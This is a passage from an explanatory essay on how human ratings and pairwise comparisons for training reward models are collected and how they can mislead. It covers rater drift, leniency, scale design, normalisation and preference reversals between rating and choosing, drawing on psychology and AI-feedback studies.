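There is similar evidence for chatbots. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only models whose versions stayed fixed. Voters see two anonymous answers and can pick one, call a tie or say that both are bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, although it had fallen in the first months of the data.

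Voters may have been asking harder questions. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of prompts still left a rise of 1.63 points, but the data didn't include the prompts themselves. The rise also appeared among returning voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address. Voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so a developer can't restore the old standard just by hiring new raters.

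Chen and colleagues found no sign that voters became harsher right after seeing a strong model. This is more consistent with a standard that people build up over weeks than with one that shifts with each answer. But the votes can't show whether people came to expect more or became better at spotting flaws.

Pooling scores from different rounds can distort what a reward model learns. If the model trains on the example answer with scores of 4.1 and 2.0 from two rounds, it minimizes squared-error loss by predicting about 3. If a developer builds comparisons by pairing high scores with low ones across rounds, the answer with a quality of 60 can rank above the answer with a quality of 75.

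### Lenient, strict and extreme raters

People also use scales differently. Some are lenient and some strict, and some stay near the middle while others mainly use the ends. Gailit and colleagues chose a slider for their study to capture subtle differences, but one of their three annotators scored 391 of the 1,000 texts at 0 and 234 at 100. The other two didn't favor the ends in this way.

Differences in leniency can reverse an order on which everyone agrees. Suppose two raters both think answer B is better than answer A:

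| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 6 | 7 |
| Strict rater | 2 | 4 |

Suppose a lenient rater would give answer A a 6 and answer B a 7, while a strict rater would give them a 2 and a 4. If the lenient rater scores only A and the strict rater scores only B, A wins by 6 to 4, even though both raters prefer B. If the assignments are swapped, B wins by 7 to 2, so the order is right but the gap is exaggerated. With many raters and random assignment, these errors cancel out, and the averages approach 4 for A and 5.5 for B. They don't cancel out if most answers get only one or two scores, or if strict raters happen to work on one model's answers.

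A simple precaution is to have the same person score both answers to a prompt. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from Nvidia, annotators scored two answers to each prompt one after the other. The researchers found in early analysis that this led to better calibrated scores. It also makes scoring somewhat like a comparison, since the annotator judges the second answer against the first.

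Training can make raters' standards more similar. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that the two trained people who marked each set of essays in one collection differed in average severity by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range. AI judges that scored the same essays differed by 15% to 33%. On another set of essays, the strictest and most lenient of twelve AI judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, yet the twelve judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, so a developer who checks only correlations won't notice a strict rater.

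In PRISM, the dataset in which people scored chatbots with a slider, Kirk and colleagues found that when the same person scored an identical answer again, the two scores differed by 5.8 points out of 100 on average. Scores for identical answers varied more between people. We would expect this if each person used the slider in their own way, but they may also have different opinions, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributes.

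### Points, labels and the pull of "agree"

A scale with few points forces raters to give the same score to different answers. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia's annotators also chose between the two answers they had scored. When both answers had the same helpfulness score on the five-point scale, the annotators showed a consistent preference for one in 45.5% of cases.

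Adding points to a scale helps only up to a limit. In 2000, Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points and on one with 101. Scales with two, three or four points performed worst on several measures of reliability and validity. Performance improved up to about seven points, and answers tended to be less stable over time on scales with more than ten. This is close to what Miller's limit would suggest.

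The best number of levels also depends on the quality being scored. In a pilot study for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), people found five levels more confusing for similarity of style than for similarity of content, so the researchers cut the style scale to three. They asked for only a yes or no on whether a reply was reasonable, because they thought people mostly judge reasonableness that way.

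The numbers on a scale can change how people interpret it. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues reported in 1991 that when people rated their success in life from 0 to 10, 34% chose a value from 0 to 5. When the same eleven points ran from −5 to 5, only 13% chose a value from −5 to 0. People seem to have read 0 on the first scale as an absence of success and −5 on the second as failure. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers on their slider to avoid anchoring.

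Scales that ask how far a rater agrees with a statement can also be skewed because some people tend to agree with whatever the statement says. In a 2010 review by Jon Krosnick and Stanley Presser, an average of 52% of people across ten studies agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. If raters behave the same way, their responses to "This answer is safe" will make an answer look safer than their responses to "This answer is unsafe". Asking "How safe is this answer?", with a label for each level, avoids the problem because there is no statement to agree with.

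### Correcting for the rater

The commonest repair is to normalise each rater's scores:

z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

The lenient rater's scores have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so A becomes −1 and B becomes 1. The strict rater's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, which also gives −1 and 1. B now gets the higher score no matter which rater scores which answer. Any two different scores from one person become −1 and 1, so developers need many scores from each person. *QoNext* (2025) used this method on ratings of language model answers from more than 70 people, each of whom scored 54 answers per session. *IKIWISI* (2025), a study of a tool for checking AI systems that interpret images, instead subtracted each participant's mean and then put everyone's ratings on a common scale from 0 to 1.

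Normalising assumes that raters saw equally good outputs and were equally satisfied with them. Suppose the lenient rater rents in England, where the model gets the deposit rules right, and the strict rater lives in a country whose rules it often gets wrong. The scores of 2 and 4 then reflect poor answers rather than a strict personality. Normalisation makes the two people look equally well served, and it erases the second person's twice as large difference between A and B.

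A better-informed correction compares raters on outputs they have in common. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) estimates how far each listener's ratings are above or below other people's ratings of the same recordings, and subtracts the difference. It also tests fitting a straight line, to allow for listeners who use a narrow part of the scale or mainly its extremes. Subtraction assumes that a strict rater is equally strict about good and bad outputs, which *LLM Judges as Raters* found untrue of AI judges. Both versions treat the average opinion as correct, so they treat a minority's different values as rater bias.

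Developers can also estimate quality and rater effects together:

score = rater's leniency + rater's stretch × quality of the output + error

A statistical model of the scores can separate an answer's quality from each rater's strictness and "stretch", which is large for someone who uses the whole scale and small for someone who stays near the middle. The reward model can then be trained to predict quality alone. This works only if raters' workloads overlap. If one group scores only the old model's outputs and another scores only the new model's, there is no way to tell from the scores whether the second group is stricter or the new outputs are worse.

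Anchors, which are examples with known scores or fixed items that every rater judges, can provide a common reference for scores. Using them assumes that all raters understand the examples in the same way and apply them throughout. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which scores shifted with the mix of good and bad recordings even though the anchors stayed the same.

Fixed items can also track changes over time. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it from each model's own votes, which reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They caution that developers shouldn't always remove such drift, because harsher votes are accurate if people now need more from an assistant.

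### What a score can record

If both deposit answers get the law wrong, choosing the better one still produces a winner, whereas ratings of 1 and 1 show that the model failed. Some comparison interfaces add a button for rejecting both answers, and about 17% of the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied were "both are bad". But this information is easy to lose. When Chen and colleagues calculated each model's strength, they counted such a vote as half a win for each side, like an ordinary tie. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could mark both answers as invalid, but its researchers left those judgements out of the data.

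Wang, Dong and colleagues point out that ratings, unlike comparisons, can also make rewards comparable between prompts. But this works only to the extent that raters apply the same standard to every prompt. A rater who expects less from a poem than from an answer about taxes may give both a 4.

Finally, a rater can score several qualities separately. In *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators scored answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* kept the same attributes but used about 1,000 annotators, with at least three per answer. At first the annotators agreed only moderately on helpfulness, with a weighted kappa of 0.47. Clearer guidelines, quality checks and the removal of outlying scores raised the kappa to 0.79. For coherence, it rose from 0.17 to only 0.43, perhaps because the average score was 3.6 out of 4, leaving few real differences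 to agree on. The researchers and their contractor discarded about half of all annotations, so some of the final agreement comes from removing disagreement.

Annotators who give an answer several scores may not be judging each quality separately. In *HelpSteer2*, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so either one predicts about 89% of the variation in the other. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more to helpfulness once nearly all answers are coherent. Annotators may also have let an overall impression influence both scores, as Hosking and colleagues' raters seem to have done. The order of questions could matter too, since *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (2026) cites evidence that consumers give a different overall rating after rating individual features. Verbosity in *HelpSteer2* had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness.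 Scoring it separately gives a reward model a chance to learn that a longer answer isn't automatically better.

Scoring attributes separately also lets the developer decide how much each one matters. A rater who chooses between an accurate answer and a warm one makes that trade-off personally. For part of their training, Wang, Dong and colleagues combined the predicted scores as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rather than asking the annotators how much each quality was worth.

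## Why do ratings and comparisons of the same thing disagree?

A rater who gives answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 may still pick B when asked to choose between them. Developers assume otherwise whenever they turn scores into pairs. Psychologists showed more than fifty years ago that such reversals can happen, and that they can run mostly in one direction, even when people get several chances to reconsider.

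### Bets that people choose but price lower

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people judge pairs of bets such as this one:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Risky bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average:

Safe: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
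Risky: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

Participants first saw pairs of bets, one safe and one risky, and chose which they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. People who had chosen the safe bet often priced the risky one higher, even though their choice implied that they valued the safe bet more.

| Participants | Price they stated | Stakes | Chose safe bet: priced risky bet higher | Chose risky bet: priced safe bet higher |
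|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Real money | 56% | 11% |

Most of the contradictions went in one direction, whereas careless mistakes should produce them in both. In the first experiment, participants also felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about those they didn't.

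In the experiment with real money, participants made each choice three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had each time chosen a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. But he had priced the first bet at 400 points and the second at between 500 and 650. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

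The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit this work as applied to economics, and reported the results in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). The reversals still occurred, and were more common when participants played for real money, although later economists have questioned the measure used in that comparison.

*The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) examines incentives, repetition, feedback and markets, which Collins and James (2015) credit with making reversals less frequent. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals were equally common in both directions, as random errors would be. People who rate AI outputs seldom get that kind of feedback.

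### When the answer is in the same units

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. Choosing has no such natural starting point. In their first experiment, selling prices for risky bets averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, while those for safe bets averaged 7 cents below it. In the second, bigger prizes in the risky bets made people more likely to price them higher but had no effect on which bet they chose. Bigger losses affected choices but not prices.

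In 1990, Slovic, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed a more general explanation, called scale compatibility. An attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the response, so a prize in dollars influences a price in dollars more than it influences a choice. They found fewer reversals when the prizes had no price attached, such as a dinner for two.

Few qualities of an AI answer come in the same units as a five-point scale, so compatibility probably explains little of the gap between ordinary ratings and comparisons. It could matter in special cases, such as when an answer includes the statement that the model is "90% confident" and the rater, scoring it out of 100, starts from 90. If raters have to estimate how many minutes an answer saved, its length may affect their rating more than it would affect a choice between answers. Both examples are extrapolations from the experiments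 with bets.

### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Participants gave a different kind of answer when choosing than when pricing, and they also saw two bets instead of one. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) kept the kind of answer the same and changed only how many options people saw. He asked 116 students to imagine being music students with $10 to $50 to spend on a second-hand music dictionary.

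| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |

Students who saw both dictionaries (joint evaluation) would pay more for B. Among students who saw only one (separate evaluation), those who saw A offered more than those who saw B. The difference in separate evaluation was fairly weak evidence by itself (p = 0.1), but the change between conditions was highly significant.

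Hsee argues that some qualities are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. The number of entries therefore has little influence on their judgment until they can compare it with another dictionary's.

If this is right, giving people the missing background knowledge should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this by asking 202 students what they would pay for one or both of two CD players. One had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%), and the other held more discs (20 against 5). Some students also learned that distortion in most players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

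| Students knew the usual range of distortion | Players seen | Less distortion, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Both | $228 | $204 |
| No | One | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | Both | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | One | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared once students knew the range. In a further experiment, Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on a score from an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing about how scores were distributed gave average ratings of 5.1 to an applicant who scored 1,100 and 5.8 to one who scored 1,400. When students knew that scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3.

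The completeness of an AI answer, like the number of entries in a dictionary, may be hard to judge without a comparison. An answer that covers five of the nine steps in a small claim can look thorough until the rater sees one that covers all nine. People recognise spelling mistakes, rudeness and refusals immediately, as they do a torn cover. Separate ratings would then reward polish more and completeness less than comparisons do.

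This explanation fits factual accuracy less well because Hsee and colleagues assume that people at least know whether more or less of something is better, as with entries or distortion. If one answer gives a landlord 14 days to return the deposit and another gives 30, a rater who sees both learns that at least one is wrong, but not which. The contradiction might prompt them to look up the rule, but if they don't, they may decide based on tone.

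When people judge an item alone, a visible flaw can outweigh useful additions. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. An obvious error may lower the rating of an AI answer in the same way. But a false statement may mislead someone, whereas broken plates can be thrown away, so a rater can have good reason to mark down a longer answer that contains one.

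### A fair settlement

Judgements about fairness can reverse too. In a 1992 study by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Sally White, which Hsee and colleagues describe, participants imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour over shared money. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When participants saw the two settlements together, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable, but when they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one more acceptable.

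Hsee and colleagues think that a payment of $600 is hard to judge alone, while unequal treatment stands out. Seeing both settlements makes it obvious that the equal one pays $100 less. They explain a study of two political candidates similarly. One candidate would create 5,000 jobs but had a conviction for a minor offence, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People voted for the first when they saw the two together, but rated the second more favourably when they judged them separately.

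Someone can care about both equality and money, and ratings and comparisons each draw attention to a different one, so the participants weren't necessarily confused. But the two sets of answers imply opposite priorities, which is a problem for a developer.

### Which way of asking is closer to what people care about?

In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that experiments showing preference reversals don't establish whether either way of evaluating is reliable.

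The case for joint evaluation is that it gives people more information. A music student presumably needs a dictionary for its entries, and the torn cover matters in separate evaluations only because people can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Hsee concluded from the dinnerware study that separate evaluations are often based on what is easy to judge rather than what is important.

An argument for evaluating answers separately is that most users see one AI answer at a time, so a difference they notice only when two are side by side may never affect them. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people comparing options overestimate how much small differences will matter to them later, when they live with only one. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI judges, similarly found that comparisons can amplify subtle and often unimportant differences in tone or style. The dictionary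 experiment would suggest almost the opposite, but the two findings are compatible because a comparison can make any difference easier to see, whether or not it matters.

Which format is better probably depends on the quality being judged. When raters judge whether an answer is pleasant to read, their reaction to it alone is close to what a user will experience. But a tenant who misses a legal deadline because an answer left it out suffers the same harm whether or not they ever saw a better answer. For accuracy and completeness, the better format is the one in which raters find more problems, which may well be comparison. The way users normally see answers is a weaker guide here, because they often can't tell what is missing.

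Ratings of AI answers are also rarely purely separate judgments. Hsee and colleagues describe the two modes as ends of a continuum, because people who judge options one after another can remember the earlier ones. A rater judging their fiftieth deposit answer knows a lot about what such answers can contain. An ordinary user who clicks thumbs up is much more like the student who sees only one dictionary.

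### Ranking values or rating them

Survey researchers have had a similar debate about whether people should rank or rate their values. The social psychologist Milton Rokeach had people rank 18 goals in life, such as freedom and a comfortable life, and 18 personal qualities, such as honesty. Nearly everyone approves of nearly all of these, so he thought that people's values showed in which ones they put first. Shalom Schwartz preferred ratings. In his 1992 survey, people score dozens of values from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Ratings make a long list manageable and let people say that two values matter equally or that they reject one altogether.

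The two formats also differ mathematically. In a ranking, one value can rise only if another falls. If people rank 13 qualities and the ranks of each vary equally across people, the average correlation between two qualities must be −1/12, or about −0.08, whatever people believe. In ratings, all the correlations can be positive, partly because some people score everything highly. Researchers using Schwartz's survey often correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating, which turns the ratings into relative priorities.

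Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick compared the formats in 1985, using a survey in which some Americans ranked 13 qualities that a child might have and others rated them. On average, both groups put the qualities in much the same order of importance. But the rankings showed a contrast between people who favoured independent judgement and people who favoured obedience, and this contrast was largely missing from the ratings. Rankings and ratings also related differently to other characteristics of the respondents. In 1988, Krosnick and Alwin traced much of the discrepancy to people who rated nearly everything alike, a common form of satisficing.

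If a developer asks people to rate the importance of accuracy, warmth and safety, they may rate all three as very important, which doesn't tell the developer which to prioritize when they conflict. A ranking forces people to choose, but someone who values two things equally can't say so, and the order they give may be arbitrary.

### Two formats for the same 500 pairs

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the feedback format changes how people judge AI answers. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small and now very old model, and averaged about 50 words. Thirteen crowdworkers scored 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the same answers in 500 pairs and could call a pair equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of the four judgements into one verdict. They then converted the scores into preferences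 and checked whether the two formats agreed.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first answer higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second answer higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The formats agreed on 13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2 = 40.6% of pairs. If the verdicts had been unrelated, but each format had produced the same overall shares of ties and wins, the expected agreement would have been

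0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 ≈ 0.33

So the ratings barely help to predict the comparison. This is the basis for the paper's main finding that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time.

Most of that disagreement involves ties. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The number of ties depends on how the researchers processed the scores. In a related analysis they rounded average scores to whole numbers, and the large share of ties suggests they did the same here. If so, average scores of 4.67 and 5.33 would count as equal, while 4.33 and 4.67 would count as different.

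Ratings and comparisons both produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs. The two winners differed in about 34% of those pairs, or 14.2% of all pairs.

### How much of this is ordinary disagreement?

Raters disagree a lot even when they use the same format, so a reversal rate of 34% is less surprising than it sounds. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between the two formats is 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%.

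That comparison is a little generous to the formats, because a verdict from three people should be more reliable than one person's. A better baseline would be the agreement between two separate panels of three using the same format, which the study doesn't report. A simple calculation shows what it might be. Suppose there are no ties and each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time. The majority of a panel of three is then right with probability

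0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

and two such panels agree with probability

0.784² + 0.216² ≈ 0.66

They would contradict each other on 34% of pairs, the same rate as between formats in Bansal and colleagues' data. In the same example, a single rater would agree with a panel 61% of the time, close to the 62.7% that Bansal and colleagues observed. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and averaging scores isn't the same as taking a majority vote, but ordinary disagreement could still account for all the outright reversals in the human data.

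People also contradict themselves within one format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and the study was about how well answers used personal information, where people may be less certain than usual.

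Other results from Bansal and colleagues are consistent with many of the reversals being close calls. The two answers' scores differed by 1.28 points on average when the formats gave different winners, compared with 1.58 when they gave the same winner. People comparing the answers also disagreed with each other more on pairs where the formats gave different winners.

The researchers also tried showing both answers together and asking for a score from 1 to 7 for each, as Hsee had done with prices. The resulting preferences disagreed with those from separate scores in 58% of 500 pairs. This might mean that seeing two answers changes the judgement even when the scale stays the same. But, as with the main result, there was no second round of separate scores to measure how much they vary on their own.

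Researchers could measure the effect of the format by having the same people judge the same pairs twice in each format, several days apart and in random order. If a person's ratings and choices disagree more often than either their two sets of ratings or their two sets of choices do, the format probably causes the extra disagreement.

### What raters say they looked for

The written explanations are the most direct evidence that people can apply different standards when rating and when comparing. Bansal and colleagues asked three people per item to explain their judgements for 50 of the instructions. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question built around the word "peeling", with strict rules on length and how often two people's names could appear. Both answers broke the rules. One was short and plain, and the other was a long story about sharing an orange.

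People comparing the answers preferred the story by two to one. One said that it "manages to make a riddle out of it" and that the plain answer was boring. Different people rated the answers, giving the plain one 4, 4 and 5, and the story 2, 1 and 2. They mostly checked the answer against the instructions, noting the missing blank, the excess words and the repeated names.

When two answers fail the same requirement, a person choosing between them needs some other reason to prefer one, whereas a person scoring a single answer can only judge it against the instructions. That would explain this case well, but one example doesn't show that comparisons favour rich answers in general. The paper's abstract describes an example of the opposite, in which raters scored a denser answer higher and people making comparisons favoured accuracy.

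Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings and comparisons from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. The two formats agreed on 42% of 42,000 pairs, against 38% expected by chance. Random lapses probably don't explain the disagreement, because the researchers used a setting that makes the model's output nearly repeatable. But the instructions and worked examples also differed between the formats, and either difference might have changed the model's judgements.

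### Each format favours its own model

The researchers then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Human judges evaluated these answers against those of an older OpenAI model, again using both ratings and comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca-7B's win rate.

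| Human judges used | Reward model trained on comparisons | Reward model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +11.2 | +5.3 |
| Ratings | +4.3 | +5.0 |

A developer who evaluated with comparisons would conclude that training on comparisons had worked twice as well, but one who had people rate each answer separately would see almost no difference. The human results don't show that each format clearly favours the model trained on it, because the 0.7-point advantage for ratings in the bottom row is too small to be meaningful with 553 instructions.

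The pattern is clearer when GPT-3.5 does the judging. In a version with a different type of reward model, the one trained on ratings had a 47.7% win rate against the older OpenAI model when judged by ratings, compared with 42.0% for the one trained on comparisons. When judged by comparisons, their win rates were 43.9% and 47.3%. The researchers also converted the ratings into pairs and trained on them with the comparison loss. Training on ratings still gave better results under ratings and worse results under comparisons, so the loss function doesn't explain the pattern. But GPT-3.5 supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the reward models may have learned how GPT-3.5 judges in each format, which may differ from how people judge.

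### Later studies with both formats

The gap looks much smaller in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where Nvidia's annotators scored two answers for helpfulness and other qualities and then chose between them. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference. In about 7% of cases, annotators had no overall preference even though the scores differed by at least a point.

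This design makes ratings and comparisons more likely to agree. The annotators scored both answers in the same task, and someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 can hardly choose the second without noticing the inconsistency. The researchers also removed the 10% of pairs on which annotators' preferences varied most. Bansal and colleagues' study has the opposite weakness, because different people used each format, so ordinary disagreement between people is counted as disagreement between formats. The format's true effect on a typical rater probably lies between the two studies' results.

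Wang and colleagues had both kinds of data for the same answers, so they could also compare reward models fairly. They used RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and one trained on plain choices scored 91.5%. Giving more weight to strong preferences raised the second figure to 92.7%. A model trained first on ratings and then on weighted choices scored highest, at 93.7%. With data this clean, the format made little difference. But RewardBench consists of comparisons, so it can't show whether models learn something from ratings that only matters when people see one answer.

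*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had experts make aesthetic judgements using both comparisons and scores. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. Much of the difference may come from how people use scales, since one expert gave extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81%. Higher agreement is an advantage of comparisons, but it doesn't show that comparisons are closer to what the experts value.

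In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), ratings and comparisons agreed. People chose which of two captions better matched its image, and the majority always picked the caption with the higher existing rating. Many of the pairs differed widely in quality, so the choice was usually obvious.

Developers can't avoid close pairs so easily, because answers from the same well-trained model are often similar and the reward model has to tell them apart. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines the formats because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be cheaper to collect but are inefficient at ordering items of similar quality. Combining them makes sense if both formats measure the same quality with different precision. But if raters apply different standards when they see two answers, as they seem to have done with the peeling question, a comparison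 may replace the order that the ratings suggest with one based on those other standards, instead of just refining it.

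## What does stating a probability or a strength of preference demand?

When a rater picks answer A over answer B, the choice doesn't show whether A is slightly or far better. *ResponseRank* gives two reasons why developers want to know. First, they can infer comparisons that nobody made. Someone who strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B probably also prefers B to C. Second, strength matters when an AI system must choose between an action that usually works but is occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre, because a slight preference for the better result may not justify the risk.

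Developers can ask raters for a probability, ask for a label such as "much better", or infer strength of preference from how long a rater takes to choose. Stating a probability demands the most. After choosing response A over response B, the rater has to review the case for B, judge how much doubt it leaves, and express that doubt as a number. They also have to decide what the number is a probability of.

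### Four meanings of "70% for A"

Suppose a tenant asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit. Answer A gives 14 days, while Answer B is friendlier and gives 30. Four raters could all enter "70% for A" and mean different things.

| Meaning | What the rater might be thinking |
|---|---|
| Confidence that A is correct | "14 days sounds right, but I haven't checked." |
| Chance of choosing A again | "It's close. On another day I might pick B." |
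| Share of people who would prefer A | "I'd always pick A, but some people will like B's tone." |
| How much better A is | "A is definitely better, by a moderate amount." |

A reward model trained on the number 0.7 would learn a margin of about 0.85, whatever the rater meant by it. That margin is right if 0.7 is the chance that the rater would choose A again, or the share of people who would choose A, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts choice probabilities into margins. It doesn't suit the rater who hasn't checked the law, whose 70% reflects doubt about which answer the margin should favour. The right margin in that case is probably large, since one of the deadlines may cost the tenant their deposit. A margin of 0.85 is also wrong for the rater who is sure that A is moderately better, because that person would choose A every time.

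Researchers usually assume what a stated probability means. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat the probability as the preference of a whole population and one rater's choice as a random draw from it. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats a label such as "70%" as an estimate of the true preference probability, and obtains the label from majority votes or an AI system's scores. A developer can't learn from either definition what a person meant by typing 70.

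A vote can be unanimous even when each annotator is barely confident. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) give the example of annotators who are all 51% sure of the same label, and who would all pick it if they had to choose. If the annotators were comparing a pair of answers, their choices would push the reward margin between them up without limit, while their stated probabilities would imply a margin of 0.04.

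### Sure, but not that sure

Psychologists have mostly studied people's confidence that they are correct, because they can check it. People are well calibrated if they are right 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure, and likewise for other percentages. In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff give the example of asking people which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal, and how likely their answer is to be right. When people say 90% on moderately difficult questions like this, they are typically right only 75% of the time.

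Whether people are overconfident depends on the question and the person. *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* found the usual "hard-easy" pattern, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In *Do opinion leaders know more?*, a survey of 2,022 people about agriculture, 52% were overconfident and 29% underconfident by more than five percentage points. But each person judged only nine statements, so one lucky guess could raise their accuracy by 11 points and move them to another group.

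Regular feedback seems to improve calibration. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, cites evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. Training also helps, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that its effects carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of their participants used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training. A developer could train raters on questions with known answers, but these results give little reason to expect that the training would improve the raters' judgements of tone or helpfulness.

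Another option is to correct people's stated probabilities statistically. In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, some people answered yes or no to whether a picture showed a blast cell (an immature blood cell), and others gave a probability. Asking for a probability made little difference to accuracy, which was 68.7%, compared with 69.8% for the yes-or-no group. The researchers then adjusted each person's probabilities to correct for habitual over- or underconfidence, which changed calibration considerably but left accuracy at 68.2%. This correction requires pictures whose right answer is known, and raters' preferences have no equivalent.

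### Round numbers and fifty-fifty

People tend to avoid precise probabilities, according to 1993 research cited in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper found that language models, which some developers use as raters, also tend to round to the nearest 5%. Even models trained to reason at length gave multiples of five 61% of the time.

Rounding does much more harm near the ends of the scale than near the middle. Moving from 52% to 50% changes the implied margin by 0.08, while moving from 97% to 95% changes it by 0.53. A rater who rounds 98% up to 100% turns a margin of 3.89 into an infinite one. Developers can avoid this by capping labels at, say, 95%, but the cap also limits how large a margin a label can express.

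Surveys that ask people for the chance of an unlikely event, such as dying of breast cancer, get suspiciously many answers of 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, concluded that some people answer 50% to mean that they have no idea. The excess disappeared when the researchers replaced an open-ended question with a scale of explicit options.

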